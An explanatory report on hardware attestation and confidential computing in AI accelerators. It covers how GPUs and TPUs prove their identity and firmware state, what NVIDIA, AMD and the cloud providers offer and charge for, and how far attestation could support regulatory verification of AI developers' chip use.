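# Hardware attestation in AI accelerators as a paid product, and its use for safety verification

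## How an AI chip proves its identity and state

Hardware attestation lets a chip give a remote party signed evidence of what it is, which firmware (low-level internal software) it runs and which settings are in force. Phones have had versions of this for years. The accelerators that train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), got it later. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version for these chips with its Hopper generation of GPUs, and opened it to early users in July 2023. Chipmakers and cloud companies sell attestation mostly as part of "confidential computing", a family of products that keep a customer's data secret from whoever runs the machine. The same evidence might also help a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner check how an AI developer uses its chips, but it is still unclear how far products designed to protect customers' secrets can do that.

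When a customer rents a server, the operator, who physically holds and runs the machines, controls the host operating system and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Encryption protects the customer's files on disk and on the network, but a processor has to work on unencrypted data, and anyone with full control of the host can ordinarily read that data from memory. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) treat this exposure of data in use as the gap that confidential computing closes. The customer also cannot verify the machine's identity just by querying its software, because the operator could have altered that software.

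An attested machine responds with a signature that its operator should be unable to produce. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the terms that NVIDIA and Google now use. An attester, here the chip, produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares that evidence with reference values, which are the maker's published measurements of known-good firmware and drivers, and gives a verdict. A relying party acts on the verdict; Google Cloud's examples are a mobile app, a storage bucket and a key management system. The document also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness, but the relying party must still decide whether to trust the system, under its own policy.

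### Why a GPU needs a CPU beside it

Confidential computing depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host's software cannot read or alter. On server processors, the TEE usually contains a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the processor gives each confidential VM its own temporary key, and the memory controller encrypts data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The operator can still switch the VM off, but an administrator who looks into its private memory finds ciphertext.

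A GPU can extend this protected area. In confidential mode, it blocks the host from accessing a region of GPU memory and exchanges encrypted sensitive data with the CPU over the PCIe bus, the link between the two chips. The data are unencrypted inside the GPU because it has to compute on them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a current system protects prompts, generated text and model weights on the CPU, on the bus, in GPU memory and on the links between GPUs.

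The GPU cannot protect the customer's data alone, because the program and data start out in the CPU's memory. The NVIDIA driver also runs there, in a VM with full rights to configure the GPU, and holds one end of the encrypted channel. A host that could read or alter that VM would have the data before the GPU received them. Gu and colleagues therefore write that the GPU's protection "cannot operate independently" of a CPU TEE, and Intel (2026) warns in the documentation of its own verification service that a GPU by itself "is not a complete TEE". A newer open standard, TDISP, lets a confidential VM admit a GPU directly into its protected area instead of passing data through a shared buffer. This removes some copying but still requires a confidential VM on a suitable CPU.

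### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA has published only an outline of what happens inside its chips. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest for H100 GPUs from open-source drivers, patents and intercepted messages between components. The description below relies largely on their account, so some internal details are inferences rather than published specifications.

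Attestation starts in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on each GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key. As far as the researchers could establish, only a single security processor on the chip can access the private key. The key and the circuitry around it form the hardware root of trust, on which every later check depends. No lower layer measures the root itself, so a verifier has to trust the manufacturer. Anyone who extracted the key, or tampered with the process that installs it, could forge evidence that would pass every later check.

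When the GPU powers on, it runs code from read-only memory. That code checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before starting it, and the check repeats up the chain. This process, called secure boot, prevents unsigned firmware from running. In a parallel process called measured boot, the hardware computes and records a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the component changes. Each stage measures the next one before handing over control, so no stage measures itself. The GPU then combines its fused secret with certain firmware measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. If the firmware covered by those measurements changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key, and the earlier certificate no longer matches.

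Next, the driver in the confidential VM and the firmware in the GPU open a secure session under SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its textbook form, the driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a*, the GPU picks *b* and sends *g^b*, and both sides can compute *g^(ab)*. Someone tapping the bus can see both messages but cannot work out the shared value. The two sides use that value to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. The researchers counted 44 keys for an H100, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out.

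The verifier now sends the GPU an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the GPU must include in whatever it signs. Without this step an operator could save a good report from a clean machine and replay it after tampering. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows the device signed the report after the nonce existed, but that the values in the report may be much older. A fingerprint taken at boot, for example, could be weeks old when the GPU signs it.

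The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is the firmware stored on the GPU board. The GPU signs the whole report with its attestation key.

A signature is useful only if the verifier can confirm whose key made it, which the certificate chain allows it to do. NVIDIA's chain has five certificates: one each for the attestation key, the individual device, the authority that provisioned the device, and the GPU model, with NVIDIA's self-signed root certificate at the top. Most of these reach the verifier through the driver, and a compromised driver could supply a complete, consistent chain of its own. The verifier therefore replaces the root certificate it receives with a copy it already holds.

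It then checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. Revocation matters more for GPUs than for websites, whose certificates soon expire anyway. In Intel's published sample results, the certificate chain for the GPU's report expires on 31 December 9999, so in practice it stays valid unless NVIDIA revokes a certificate.

To get the reference values, the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and fetches the matching files from a public NVIDIA service. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the files, then compares the measurements in the report with the permitted values. If any measurement does not match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. A full match shows that the GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA released, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. The result also depends on trusting NVIDIA, which supplies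 the key, the certificates, the revocation list and the reference values.

The verifier issues its verdict as a signed token. NVIDIA runs a verifier as a cloud service, inside an attested enclave. Customers can also run one locally, though the local version that Intel's service can use still fetches reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's developer documentation, after a pass the user or the software managing the machines must still explicitly mark the GPU as ready before it will accept confidential work. How strict the check is therefore depends on whoever wrote the policy.

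A machine must pass attestation before it can decrypt the customer's data or model. These arrive encrypted, and a program called a key broker holds the key outside the machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the key is released. An agent inside the confidential VM collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to the broker, which forwards it to an attestation service. That service evaluates the evidence against its policies and can send the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verifier. If everything passes, the agent receives a token and exchanges it for the key, which the broker delivers into the protected VM.

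### Which machine, and which program

The GPU's verdict is a device attestation, meaning that it describes only the device. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields: hardware model, a unique identifier, driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is disabled, whether the nonce and the measurements matched, and many certificate checks. No field identifies an AI model or a dataset, or shows whether the GPU is training a model or answering queries. A GPU running a prohibited training job would therefore return the same verdict as one serving a chatbot, if their firmware and settings were the same.

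The fields can be misleading even about the software closest to the chip. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a 2025 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a programmer compiled and loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel driver and was surprised that verification still passed. The reply explained that the driver carries firmware for the GPU's internal controllers, and the GPU measures that firmware once it has loaded. The GPU cannot measure the driver itself, because the driver runs on the CPU. The "driver" reference values therefore refer to the firmware that the driver delivers.

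Workload attestation verifies the software on the machine, including the driver and everything else that runs in the VM, and is usually done by the CPU's TEE. The process resembles GPU attestation. On Intel processors, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), a trusted component on the machine signs the confidential VM's boot measurements with a key that traces back to Intel, and the relying party receives the result, known as a quote. The measurements cover the VM's initial contents, and software inside the VM can add more as it runs.

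Those additions matter because a launch measurement almost immediately stops describing the workload accurately. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, an engineering post by Confidential AI, which sells such systems, describes machines that boot first and start containers (packaged programs) later, on demand. Two groups of containers on one machine therefore have the same launch attestation even though they run different code, and a key broker that checked only launch measurements would release either group's secrets to the other. To prevent this, the company had to build a separate way to identify workloads. The token described in Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* makes a similar distinction, with entries for a container's image digest, command-line arguments and environment variables, and a separate field for whether the GPU is in confidential mode.

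An image digest is a fingerprint of a program, so it is useful only to someone who has read the program or trusts someone who has. The digest stays the same whatever data the program later loads, and no measurement records why someone started the job. Workload attestation comes closer than device attestation to showing which model a machine is training, but this still depends on knowing what the measured code does with its inputs.

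### A hospital releases patient data

Suppose a hospital wants to run a diagnostic model over patient scans on rented GPUs. It encrypts the scans before uploading them and keeps the key with a broker that it controls. Under the broker's policy, the CPU report must come from a genuine, up-to-date processor with debugging off, and must show the VM image that the hospital approved, including the GPU driver and the program that reads the scans. The GPU report must come from a genuine, unrevoked GPU with debugging off and firmware that matches the reference values, and must include the nonce that the verifier has just sent. If both reports pass, the broker encrypts the scan key so that only this VM can decrypt it. This is possible because a TDX report has 64 bytes of free space where the VM can put its own public key or a hash of it.

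From the GPU report alone, the hospital would know that the setup included a sound GPU, but not whether the driver was the modified one from the forum thread or a worse one that copied every scan to the operator before passing it on. From the CPU report alone, it would know that the approved software was running in a protected VM, but nothing about the GPU, which might have outdated firmware or a revoked certificate. This second gap can be partly closed if the approved VM image contains a verifier that checks the GPU and stops on failure, because the CPU report then covers that check indirectly. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this kind of internal verifier, but the hospital then has to be sure that the software really does stop.

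A policy that checks only the overall GPU verdict can accept a machine whose CPU platform is out of date. In one sample result in Intel's documentation, both GPUs pass and the overall GPU verdict is "true", but the CPU section of the same token lists the platform as "OutOfDate", with six security advisories. The shortest sample policy on the page would accept that token because it makes only that one check, though Intel describes most of its examples as fragments to combine. In another sample result, one GPU passes, another fails the comparison with reference values, and the overall verdict is "false". The relying party then has to decide whether to reject the whole machine or take only the failed GPU out of service.

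Two passing reports might also come from different machines, with a trustworthy GPU elsewhere standing in for the one that will receive the scans. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA address this problem in a draft for a common result format, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel(r) Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). Under the draft, a relying party should release secrets only when the verifier has established that the CPU, VM and GPUs are each trusted and are bound to one another. An optional field records the binding as "true", "false" or "unknown". The result describes the machine only as it was when the evidence was collected, so if someone plugs in another GPU afterwards, the whole procedure has to start again. The draft was still under revision in July 2026, so hospitals and their suppliers cannot yet count on every verifier producing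 results in this form.

And if the approved program has a bug that leaks scans through its output, both reports will still pass. NVIDIA lists application flaws among the things its architecture does not protect against.

### Customers and inspectors

The hospital is a customer checking a host, and most of this technology exists for that case. It distrusts the operator, but it chose the software that runs inside the protected VM, so it knows which measurements to expect. It also holds the key, so it can enforce its policy without the operator's cooperation.

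When a regulator or treaty partner wants to know what an AI developer does in its own data centre, the developer owns the chips, writes the code and holds the data. The outsider has no key to withhold, so a failed check yields only a finding, which the developer may dispute. The outsider also needs to know what the measured code does, and the developer may regard that code as a trade secret. The root of trust must also hold against the chip's owner. Birkholz and colleagues treat this as an ordinary requirement and note that in many cases a device's owner, such as a mobile phone user, must not be able to extract its keys. An AI developer with engineers, laboratories and thousands of spare GPUs is much better equipped to attack the hardware than a phone user.

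Some tools already support both kinds of check. The format of Kostal and colleagues includes a "purpose" field that separates attestation of infrastructure, which a GPU can provide over a management channel, from attestation to a VM that is about to use the GPU, so that nobody can pass off one as the other. NVIDIA's software can also attest GPUs outside confidential computing, which could in principle let an inspector learn a chip's identity and firmware. But without a confidential VM beside the GPU, the inspector would get no comparable report on the workload, which is what an inspector would most want.

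A missing report also has different consequences for the hospital and the inspector. If a machine sends no report, the hospital doesn't send its key, so its scans stay encrypted. But an inspector who gets no report, or doesn't know the machine exists, learns nothing about what it is running.

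## What NVIDIA, AMD and the cloud providers offer

The evidence a machine can produce depends on its accelerator, its CPU and the mode enabled. By late 2026, customers could rent a single attested GPU from Microsoft or Google as a standard product. NVIDIA's documentation for its Hopper and Blackwell generations covers up to eight GPUs in one server. That is enough to run a large model, but developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips.

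### Hopper: one GPU, or eight with open links between them

A GPU normally reads its work directly from the CPU's memory, but a confidential VM blocks that access. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how Hopper works around this. CPU makers let a confidential VM set aside some memory pages outside its protection, where anyone who controls the host can read them. The NVIDIA driver therefore encrypts the data inside the VM and copies only the ciphertext into those pages, which are called a bounce buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the GPU's protected memory. Results return by the same route.

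The cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. Each message gets its own initialisation vector, a 96-bit number that changes with every transfer. Without it, identical messages would produce identical ciphertext, and someone watching the bus could learn from the repetition. The cipher also produces a tag, a sort of keyed fingerprint, which the receiver recomputes. If the two tags differ, the receiver rejects the message. This also defeats replay, because both ends keep their own count of the vector, so the receiver decrypts a resent message with the current number and the tags don't match.

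The sender must never use the same key and vector together twice, so it needs a new key before the vectors run out. Ninety-six bits allow about 8 × 10^28 vectors, but NVIDIA (2025) lists exhaustion as a known issue in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, where it crashes the application, in its August 2025 driver release notes. That mode cannot change keys while it runs. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker with superuser access could record the ciphertext and try to break the key. The customer's remedy is to shut down the VM and relaunch it, which disrupts any job that runs for weeks.

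Hopper's first confidential mode gives each VM one GPU. Since August 2025 an operator has been able to run several such VMs on one server, but their GPUs cannot exchange data directly. The mode therefore suits models that fit in a single GPU's memory, which excludes most of the largest ones.

In NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, the operator assigns one VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. The driver still encrypts data passing between the CPU and the GPUs, but data on NVLink, the fast connection among the GPUs, is unencrypted. NVIDIA said when it announced the mode's general release that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Because unencrypted data crosses the switches, the verifier also needs to know their state, so attestation in this mode measures both the GPUs and the switches.

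The risk from the unencrypted links between the GPUs depends on the attacker. One VM holds every GPU in the group, so another customer on the same machine has no obvious way to read the data. Someone with physical access to the links could in principle read data there that would be encrypted on the PCIe bus. A customer of a large cloud provider may accept that risk, but an inspector checking a developer's own data centre has more reason to worry, because the developer's staff can open the servers.

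NVIDIA supports Protected PCIe only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight Hopper GPUs and four switches, and only with its own library for communication between GPUs. Neither Hopper mode supports GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. Clusters normally use it to move data quickly between servers. Without it, that traffic has to pass through the confidential VM on each machine, which makes both modes less suited to training across many servers.

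Confidential mode also restricts several maintenance tools. Data-centre servers carry a small management processor through which technicians can control the whole machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU blocks this processor from reaching customer data and lets it read only basic hardware health information. Confidential mode also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, because the counters could let an observer infer what the chip is doing. This protects the customer, but an inspector might want that same information. Programmers who need the counters can start the GPU in a developer mode, which keeps the encryption running but fails attestation.

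NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes give minimum firmware versions for the H100 and H200, and also for the H800 and H20, which NVIDIA designed for sale in China under US export controls. So on paper, at least some of the chips that matter most for cross-border agreements support attestation.

### Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the NVLink traffic that Protected PCIe leaves unencrypted. In an August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode that does this for up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM. But according to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, the company supported only one Blackwell GPU per VM, a limit it called temporary. The notes also restricted Protected PCIe to Hopper, so a customer who wanted eight confidential GPUs in one VM then had to use the older chips.

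A newer post, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, lists eight-GPU confidential computing with NVLink encryption as a feature of its HGX B200 and B300 servers. The gap between the white paper and the release notes matters for planning, because a white paper may describe what the silicon can do, but a customer can use a mode only after NVIDIA has shipped the matching firmware and drivers. This also affects inspectors, since two identical chips may support different modes if one has older firmware.

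Unlike the H100 and B200, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card that NVIDIA sells for general server work, encrypts data moving between the GPU and its memory chips. This is probably because those chips sit on the circuit board, where a probe could reach the wires, whereas the H100 and B200 have their memory in the same package as the processor. In August 2025, NVIDIA's support for the RTX PRO 6000 was also limited to one GPU at a time, and neither this card nor the B200 could yet change encryption keys during a session.

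Blackwell can also use TDISP to avoid the bounce buffer. Once the confidential VM has established trust with the GPU, the GPU can read and write the VM's protected memory directly. A companion standard called IDE encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link and protects its integrity in case someone attaches a probe. The CPU and GPU must both support the two standards, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through.

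With a bounce buffer, the CPU confines the GPU to the shared pages, so a malicious or faulty GPU cannot reach the rest of the VM's memory. TDISP removes this restriction for a device that the VM has accepted. The check on the GPU's identity and firmware therefore has to come before direct access, and a mistake in that check could expose memory that a bounce buffer would have protected.

TDISP support on Blackwell was still mostly a plan in August 2025. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP in one passage as an alternative available with the right CPU, firmware and drivers, and in another as a future feature. That month's release notes list only bounce buffers.

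### Whole racks, and AMD's accelerators

NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, moves the boundary of confidential computing from the server to the rack. In January 2026 the company announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs, as its first rack-scale system with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. That would be nine times the largest group on Hopper or Blackwell. Google plans to rent out the same hardware. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) announced it as a bare-metal product, which gives the customer the physical machine without Google's hypervisor. Renting out the machine does not necessarily mean offering its confidential mode, and the history of Blackwell's eight-GPU mode is a reason to wait for release notes.

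AMD makes both server CPUs and AI accelerators, so it could supply both the CPU and the accelerator for a confidential machine. Its Instinct MI350P accelerator has secure boot and device attestation, and SEV protects the VM on an AMD CPU next to it. A verifier can then check the GPU's identity and firmware, and separately check the VM. Even if both checks pass, the GPU and VM form a single protected area only if something also protects the data moving between the chips, as the bounce buffer does for NVIDIA, or gives the GPU access to the VM's own memory.

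In April 2026, AMD said that its next family of accelerators, the MI400, will take the second approach and bring the GPU inside the trusted domain through TDISP. It plans to sell them in a rack called Helios, alongside its own CPUs. If the design works as described, AMD would supply the roots of trust for both the CPU and the GPU. This might make it easier to tie the CPU and GPU reports to the same machine, one of the weak points in the hospital example. The customer would also have only one manufacturer to trust, instead of the two in a system that pairs NVIDIA GPUs with Intel or AMD CPUs.

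### What a customer can rent

Microsoft was the first cloud provider to offer confidential H100s, according to Vikas Bhatia, who runs the product line there. NVIDIA's *Now in General Availability* announced the end of the preview. Microsoft's documentation lists one family of confidential GPU machines, NCCads H100 v5, which pairs a fourth-generation AMD EPYC processor running SEV-SNP with an H100. Customers cannot resize these machines, and the documentation lists only one qualified operating system, Ubuntu 22.04. Microsoft's recent reference design for sensitive AI work, developed with NVIDIA and Protopia AI, still uses this family.

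Google Cloud followed with a confidential H100 machine, which its *release notes* list as in preview from April 2025 and generally available from 31 July 2025, two years after NVIDIA opened the feature to early users. Its *From clicks to clusters* introduced the machines as the company's first confidential GPUs. Each machine has one H100 and an Intel CPU with TDX.

Google Cloud's confidential H100 machines are generally available, but only in a few places and on restricted terms. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists three zones (individual data-centre locations), two in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Customers cannot reserve the machines in advance or join them into clusters. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, they also cannot rent them on demand. They can use spot capacity, which Google may reclaim at short notice, or file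 a "flex-start" request and wait until a machine is free. A company could test a product on these terms, but would have trouble running a service that must stay available, such as hospital diagnostics.

According to the same guide, the customer still has to enable confidential mode on the attached GPU after creating the confidential VM. An H100 that can attest in this mode may therefore not be running in it, and most customers who rent H100s have no need to turn it on.

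In 2026 Google added a confidential version of its G4 machine, with one RTX PRO 6000 and a fifth-generation AMD EPYC processor. It opened in preview in June and became generally available on 7 August. It looks much more like a normal cloud service, as Google Cloud lists it in 36 zones, and *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) says customers can buy it on demand, by reservation or as spot capacity. At least one newer confidential GPU is therefore on general sale, but it is a smaller card than those developers use to train frontier models.

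The G4 machine also has weaker CPU protection, because Google runs it with AMD's older SEV technology rather than SEV-SNP. SEV encrypts the VM's memory, but the host may still be able to tamper with it, for instance by replacing a new encrypted page with an old one. SEV-SNP is designed to stop such attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat SEV as the minimum for an NVIDIA confidential GPU on an AMD processor and recommend SEV-SNP. The confidential GPU that Google offers most widely therefore meets NVIDIA's requirement but not its recommendation. A customer whose policy checks only the GPU's attestation result would not detect that the machine lacks SEV-SNP.

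In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too heavy for its phones and computers, to Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes machines with Blackwell GPUs, Intel CPUs running TDX, and Google's own Titan security chip. Google's public catalogue pairs its only confidential Blackwell card with an AMD processor, so the Apple machines appear to be a separate, unlisted design. Apple and Google also developed an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Few customers could ask for that, but it shows that a buyer with enough bargaining power can get a cloud provider to open up parts of the system that attestation alone doesn't reveal.

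On any rented machine, the protection covers only what runs inside the protected area. A commercial AI service also has gateways that route requests, logs, and caches that store recent results, and any of these may sit outside that area. Microsoft notes in its post about the Protopia design that attesting a GPU does not show how a gateway or a cache handles a request. To address this, Google offers open-source tools that encrypt a prompt on the user's device. The user's software first checks the server's attestation, and only the program inside the protected VM can then decrypt the prompt. Lugani and Narjala describe the same protection for the model's reply.

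### Google's confidential TPU

On 9 November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two additions to Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the accelerators that Google designs itself. The 8tx is the one that supports confidential computing. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that it uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, Google's training chip, but has a lower-latency network and an AMD EPYC host processor instead of Google's own Axion CPU.

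Google has not explained the choice. TechRadar suggests that Google chose hardware it had already audited. All of Google's confidential VMs run on AMD or Intel processors, and AMD says Google's security experts have examined the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. With Axion, Google would have had to qualify a new root of trust before it could sell the product. This explanation seems plausible, but it is the reporter's inference.

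According to AMD, SEV on the host extends the protected environment to the accelerators. It gives each TPU direct access to protected memory only after checking the TPU's identity and security configuration. Prompts, model weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU computes. This sequence closely resembles TDISP, but since the description comes from a news report, it is weak evidence that Google uses the standard. TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet assess this design even to the partial extent that they can assess NVIDIA's.

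AMD's and Google's statements also differ on whether the product exists yet. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports AMD's announcement that its processors "are now powering" the system. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still marked the 8tx "Coming soon", and Google's list of supported configurations ruled out attaching any TPU to a confidential VM. The statements could both be true if Google is running the machines internally, but Google's are more relevant to customers because they describe what customers can use.

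Google describes the 8tx as a system for confidential inference that also suits small-scale training, and aims it at governments and regulated companies. For the largest training runs, Google offers the 8t, which uses the same silicon and which it connects in groups of 9,600 chips. The 8tx therefore covers work in which customers bring secrets to Google's hardware, but it does not obviously cover the largest training runs, which a regulator would most want to know about.

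Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, told reporters that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres, and Oracle has said that it will offer TPUs on its cloud. If an AI company puts its model on a TPU in a bank's building, it has to rely on attestation to know that the bank cannot copy the weights. This is closer to an inspector's position than the ordinary cloud case is, because the machine is on the premises of the party being checked. However, the AI company still has a key it can withhold, which an inspector does not.

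### Who gets to run the verifier

According to NVIDIA, its remote verifier checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements in one bundle. This is convenient, but it means the company that made the GPU also decides whether the GPU passes. A customer who runs the local verifier instead has to keep it up to date with the hardware. In August 2025, Hopper needed version 2.5.0 or later, Blackwell needed 2.6.0, and Protected PCIe had a separate verifier.

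Microsoft's Azure Attestation service can assess the confidential VM, while NVIDIA's attestation covers the GPU. A hardware key store can release the customer's keys once attestation succeeds. The customer configures the policy and so has to make sure it requires both checks. The operator's own service assesses the VM, even though the product is meant for customers who would rather not trust the operator.

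Google has tried to meet that objection in Confidential Space, a service in which several organisations can pool data without showing it to each other or to Google. Since June 2026, customers have been able to use Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, instead of a Google verifier. Lugani and Narjala present this as separating the check from the cloud provider, which it does. However, Confidential Space also supports Hopper GPUs, and Google's confidential H100 machines have Intel processors, so a customer who uses Trust Authority with these machines is relying on Intel to verify evidence from its own CPUs.

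There is even less choice for the GPU itself, because NVIDIA supplies the reference values no matter who checks the GPU's measurements against them. A regulator that ran its own verifier would no longer need to trust the cloud provider or the AI developer for the verdict, but it would still need to trust NVIDIA.

An organisation that writes its own verifier must also maintain it. In October 2025 a firmware update changed the format of the reports from Google's SEV-SNP machines, and Google Cloud warned that software written for the old format might break. Earlier that year, remote attestation stopped working on SEV-SNP and TDX machines with two newer Linux versions, and Google advised customers to go back to older ones. Neither problem was caused by an attack, so a relying party that treats every failed check as tampering would have raised false alarms both times. Ignoring failed checks is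 no better, because real tampering could then go unnoticed.

Customers also decide how often to run attestation. NVIDIA describes it as typically a single event at startup, although its release notes recommend repeating it regularly. The decision stays with customers whichever verifier they use, because a verifier can check only the evidence that someone sends it.

The table is current as of early December 2026. Entries for announcements record what the maker has said about the product.

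| Chip and mode | Protected links | Largest protected group | Verifier | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, single GPU | CPU to GPU, through a bounce buffer | 1 GPU | NVIDIA's service, local verifier or Intel Trust Authority; Azure Attestation for the VM on Azure | Azure and Google Cloud (H100) |
| NVIDIA Hopper, Protected PCIe | CPU to GPU; NVLink unencrypted | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | NVIDIA's Protected PCIe verifier | General release for eight-GPU H100 and H200 servers |
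| NVIDIA Blackwell B200 and B300 | CPU to GPU; NVLink | 8 GPUs | NVIDIA's service or local verifier | Supported by NVIDIA on its HGX servers |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | CPU to GPU; GPU to its memory | 1 GPU on Google Cloud | NVIDIA's service or local verifier | Google Cloud, since August 2026 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | CPU to GPU; NVLink | 72 GPUs | Unclear | Announced January 2026 |
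| AMD MI400 family | CPU to GPU, through TDISP | Unclear | Unclear | Design described by AMD in April 2026 |
| Google TPU 8tx | AMD host to TPU | Unclear | Unclear; key security details unpublished | Announced November 2026, "Coming soon" |

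## What licences and price lists charge for

NVIDIA charges for commercial use of the reference values and revocation data that every verifier of its GPUs needs. Cloud providers may add their own charge. At list prices, Google charges roughly a tenth more for a confidential H100, while Microsoft charges nothing extra. Buyers of attested machines also have fewer sizes, regions and discounts to choose from, which can raise their costs.

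### What NVIDIA's licence covers

The *Product-Specific Terms for NVIDIA Confidential Computing* (NVIDIA, 2026), last modified on 4 September, define the product as NVIDIA's "Attestation Suite" used with its data-centre driver and CUDA, its programming toolkit for GPUs. The driver and toolkit come under separate licences, so this contract licenses only attestation, although NVIDIA calls the product confidential computing. It covers the attestation software and three online services: the remote verifier, the source of reference values, and the service that reports whether a certificate is still valid.

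A company therefore probably can't avoid the licence by writing its own verifier, since the verifier would still use the licensed services. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the GPU is in confidential mode, so a company that used the suite only to check the firmware of ordinary GPUs might need a licence too, though the terms don't address that case.

Commercial use requires a commercial Enterprise Product licence from NVIDIA. A company that pays for one may use the suite itself, offer it as a service, or distribute it inside a product. A cloud provider can therefore hold the licence and let its customers use the suite, so the hospital in the earlier example might never sign anything with NVIDIA. A bank that runs its own GPUs does not appear to be exempt, because licensees must keep records of any use "in production" as well as use in products for others.

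A company may use the suite for free, without a licence, only to develop a product, and must buy a licence before it offers or distributes that product. The summary in NVIDIA's *End-user License Agreement* sets a slightly later threshold, when the company offers the software "within a paid commercial service", so it is unclear whether a company needs a licence to give away a finished product. NVIDIA (2025), the research and development terms for an earlier free tier, let customers use the services internally for testing, development and research, but not in production. Customers also needed written approval to use the results to build competing products. The 2026 free-use clause no longer mentions research, and an auditor who neither develops nor sells a product fits neither of its categories well.

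Paying customers also get a service-level agreement for the online services, which the 2025 research tier excluded. If NVIDIA's verifier went down, the hospital's key broker might be unable to release the key, and the model would then fail to start even though the hardware was sound. A local verifier reduces this risk, as Intel points out for its own service, because it doesn't have to call NVIDIA's verifier at that moment.

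Between NVIDIA and a paying licensee, the licensee still assumes all liability connected with its product. If a provider tells its customers that a GPU is sound and it turns out not to be, the provider is responsible.

### Data, audits and the right to go to NVIDIA directly

NVIDIA also collects more data than it used to. Its November 2025 terms covered IP addresses and information that uniquely identifies each GPU. The 2026 version adds service metadata, device attestation data and usage data from the attestation software, along with the customer's name, email address and proof of entitlement. In principle, NVIDIA could therefore link a particular chip to a paying account and a network address each time its remote verifier checks the chip. NVIDIA promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them, but sets no deadline.

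Both versions list the "device unique identity key pair" among the data NVIDIA may collect. A key pair includes the private key, which should never leave the chip, so NVIDIA presumably means only the public key.

Licensees must report their usage as their order form requires, and keep records for at least three years after the subscription ends. NVIDIA or an independent auditor may inspect these records once a year, or more often after a past breach. A licensee that has underpaid owes the difference plus interest of up to 1.5% a month. If the shortfall is more than 5% of what it owed, the licensee also pays the reasonable costs of the audit. For example, a licensee that owed $1 million and paid $940,000, a 6% shortfall, would owe the missing $60,000, the interest and the audit costs. The audits check payment and compliance with the contract, so NVIDIA could learn from them how much attestation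 a licensee uses, but not what models it trains.

Clause 8.15 is the most useful one for a provider's customers. It forbids a licensee to prevent its end users, directly or indirectly, from using NVIDIA's attestation services themselves. Without it, a cloud provider could make customers accept its own assessment of its machines. But the clause doesn't require the provider to help, and end users who go to NVIDIA directly are presumably subject to the same rules on accounts and commercial use. It also doesn't cover outsiders who aren't end users.

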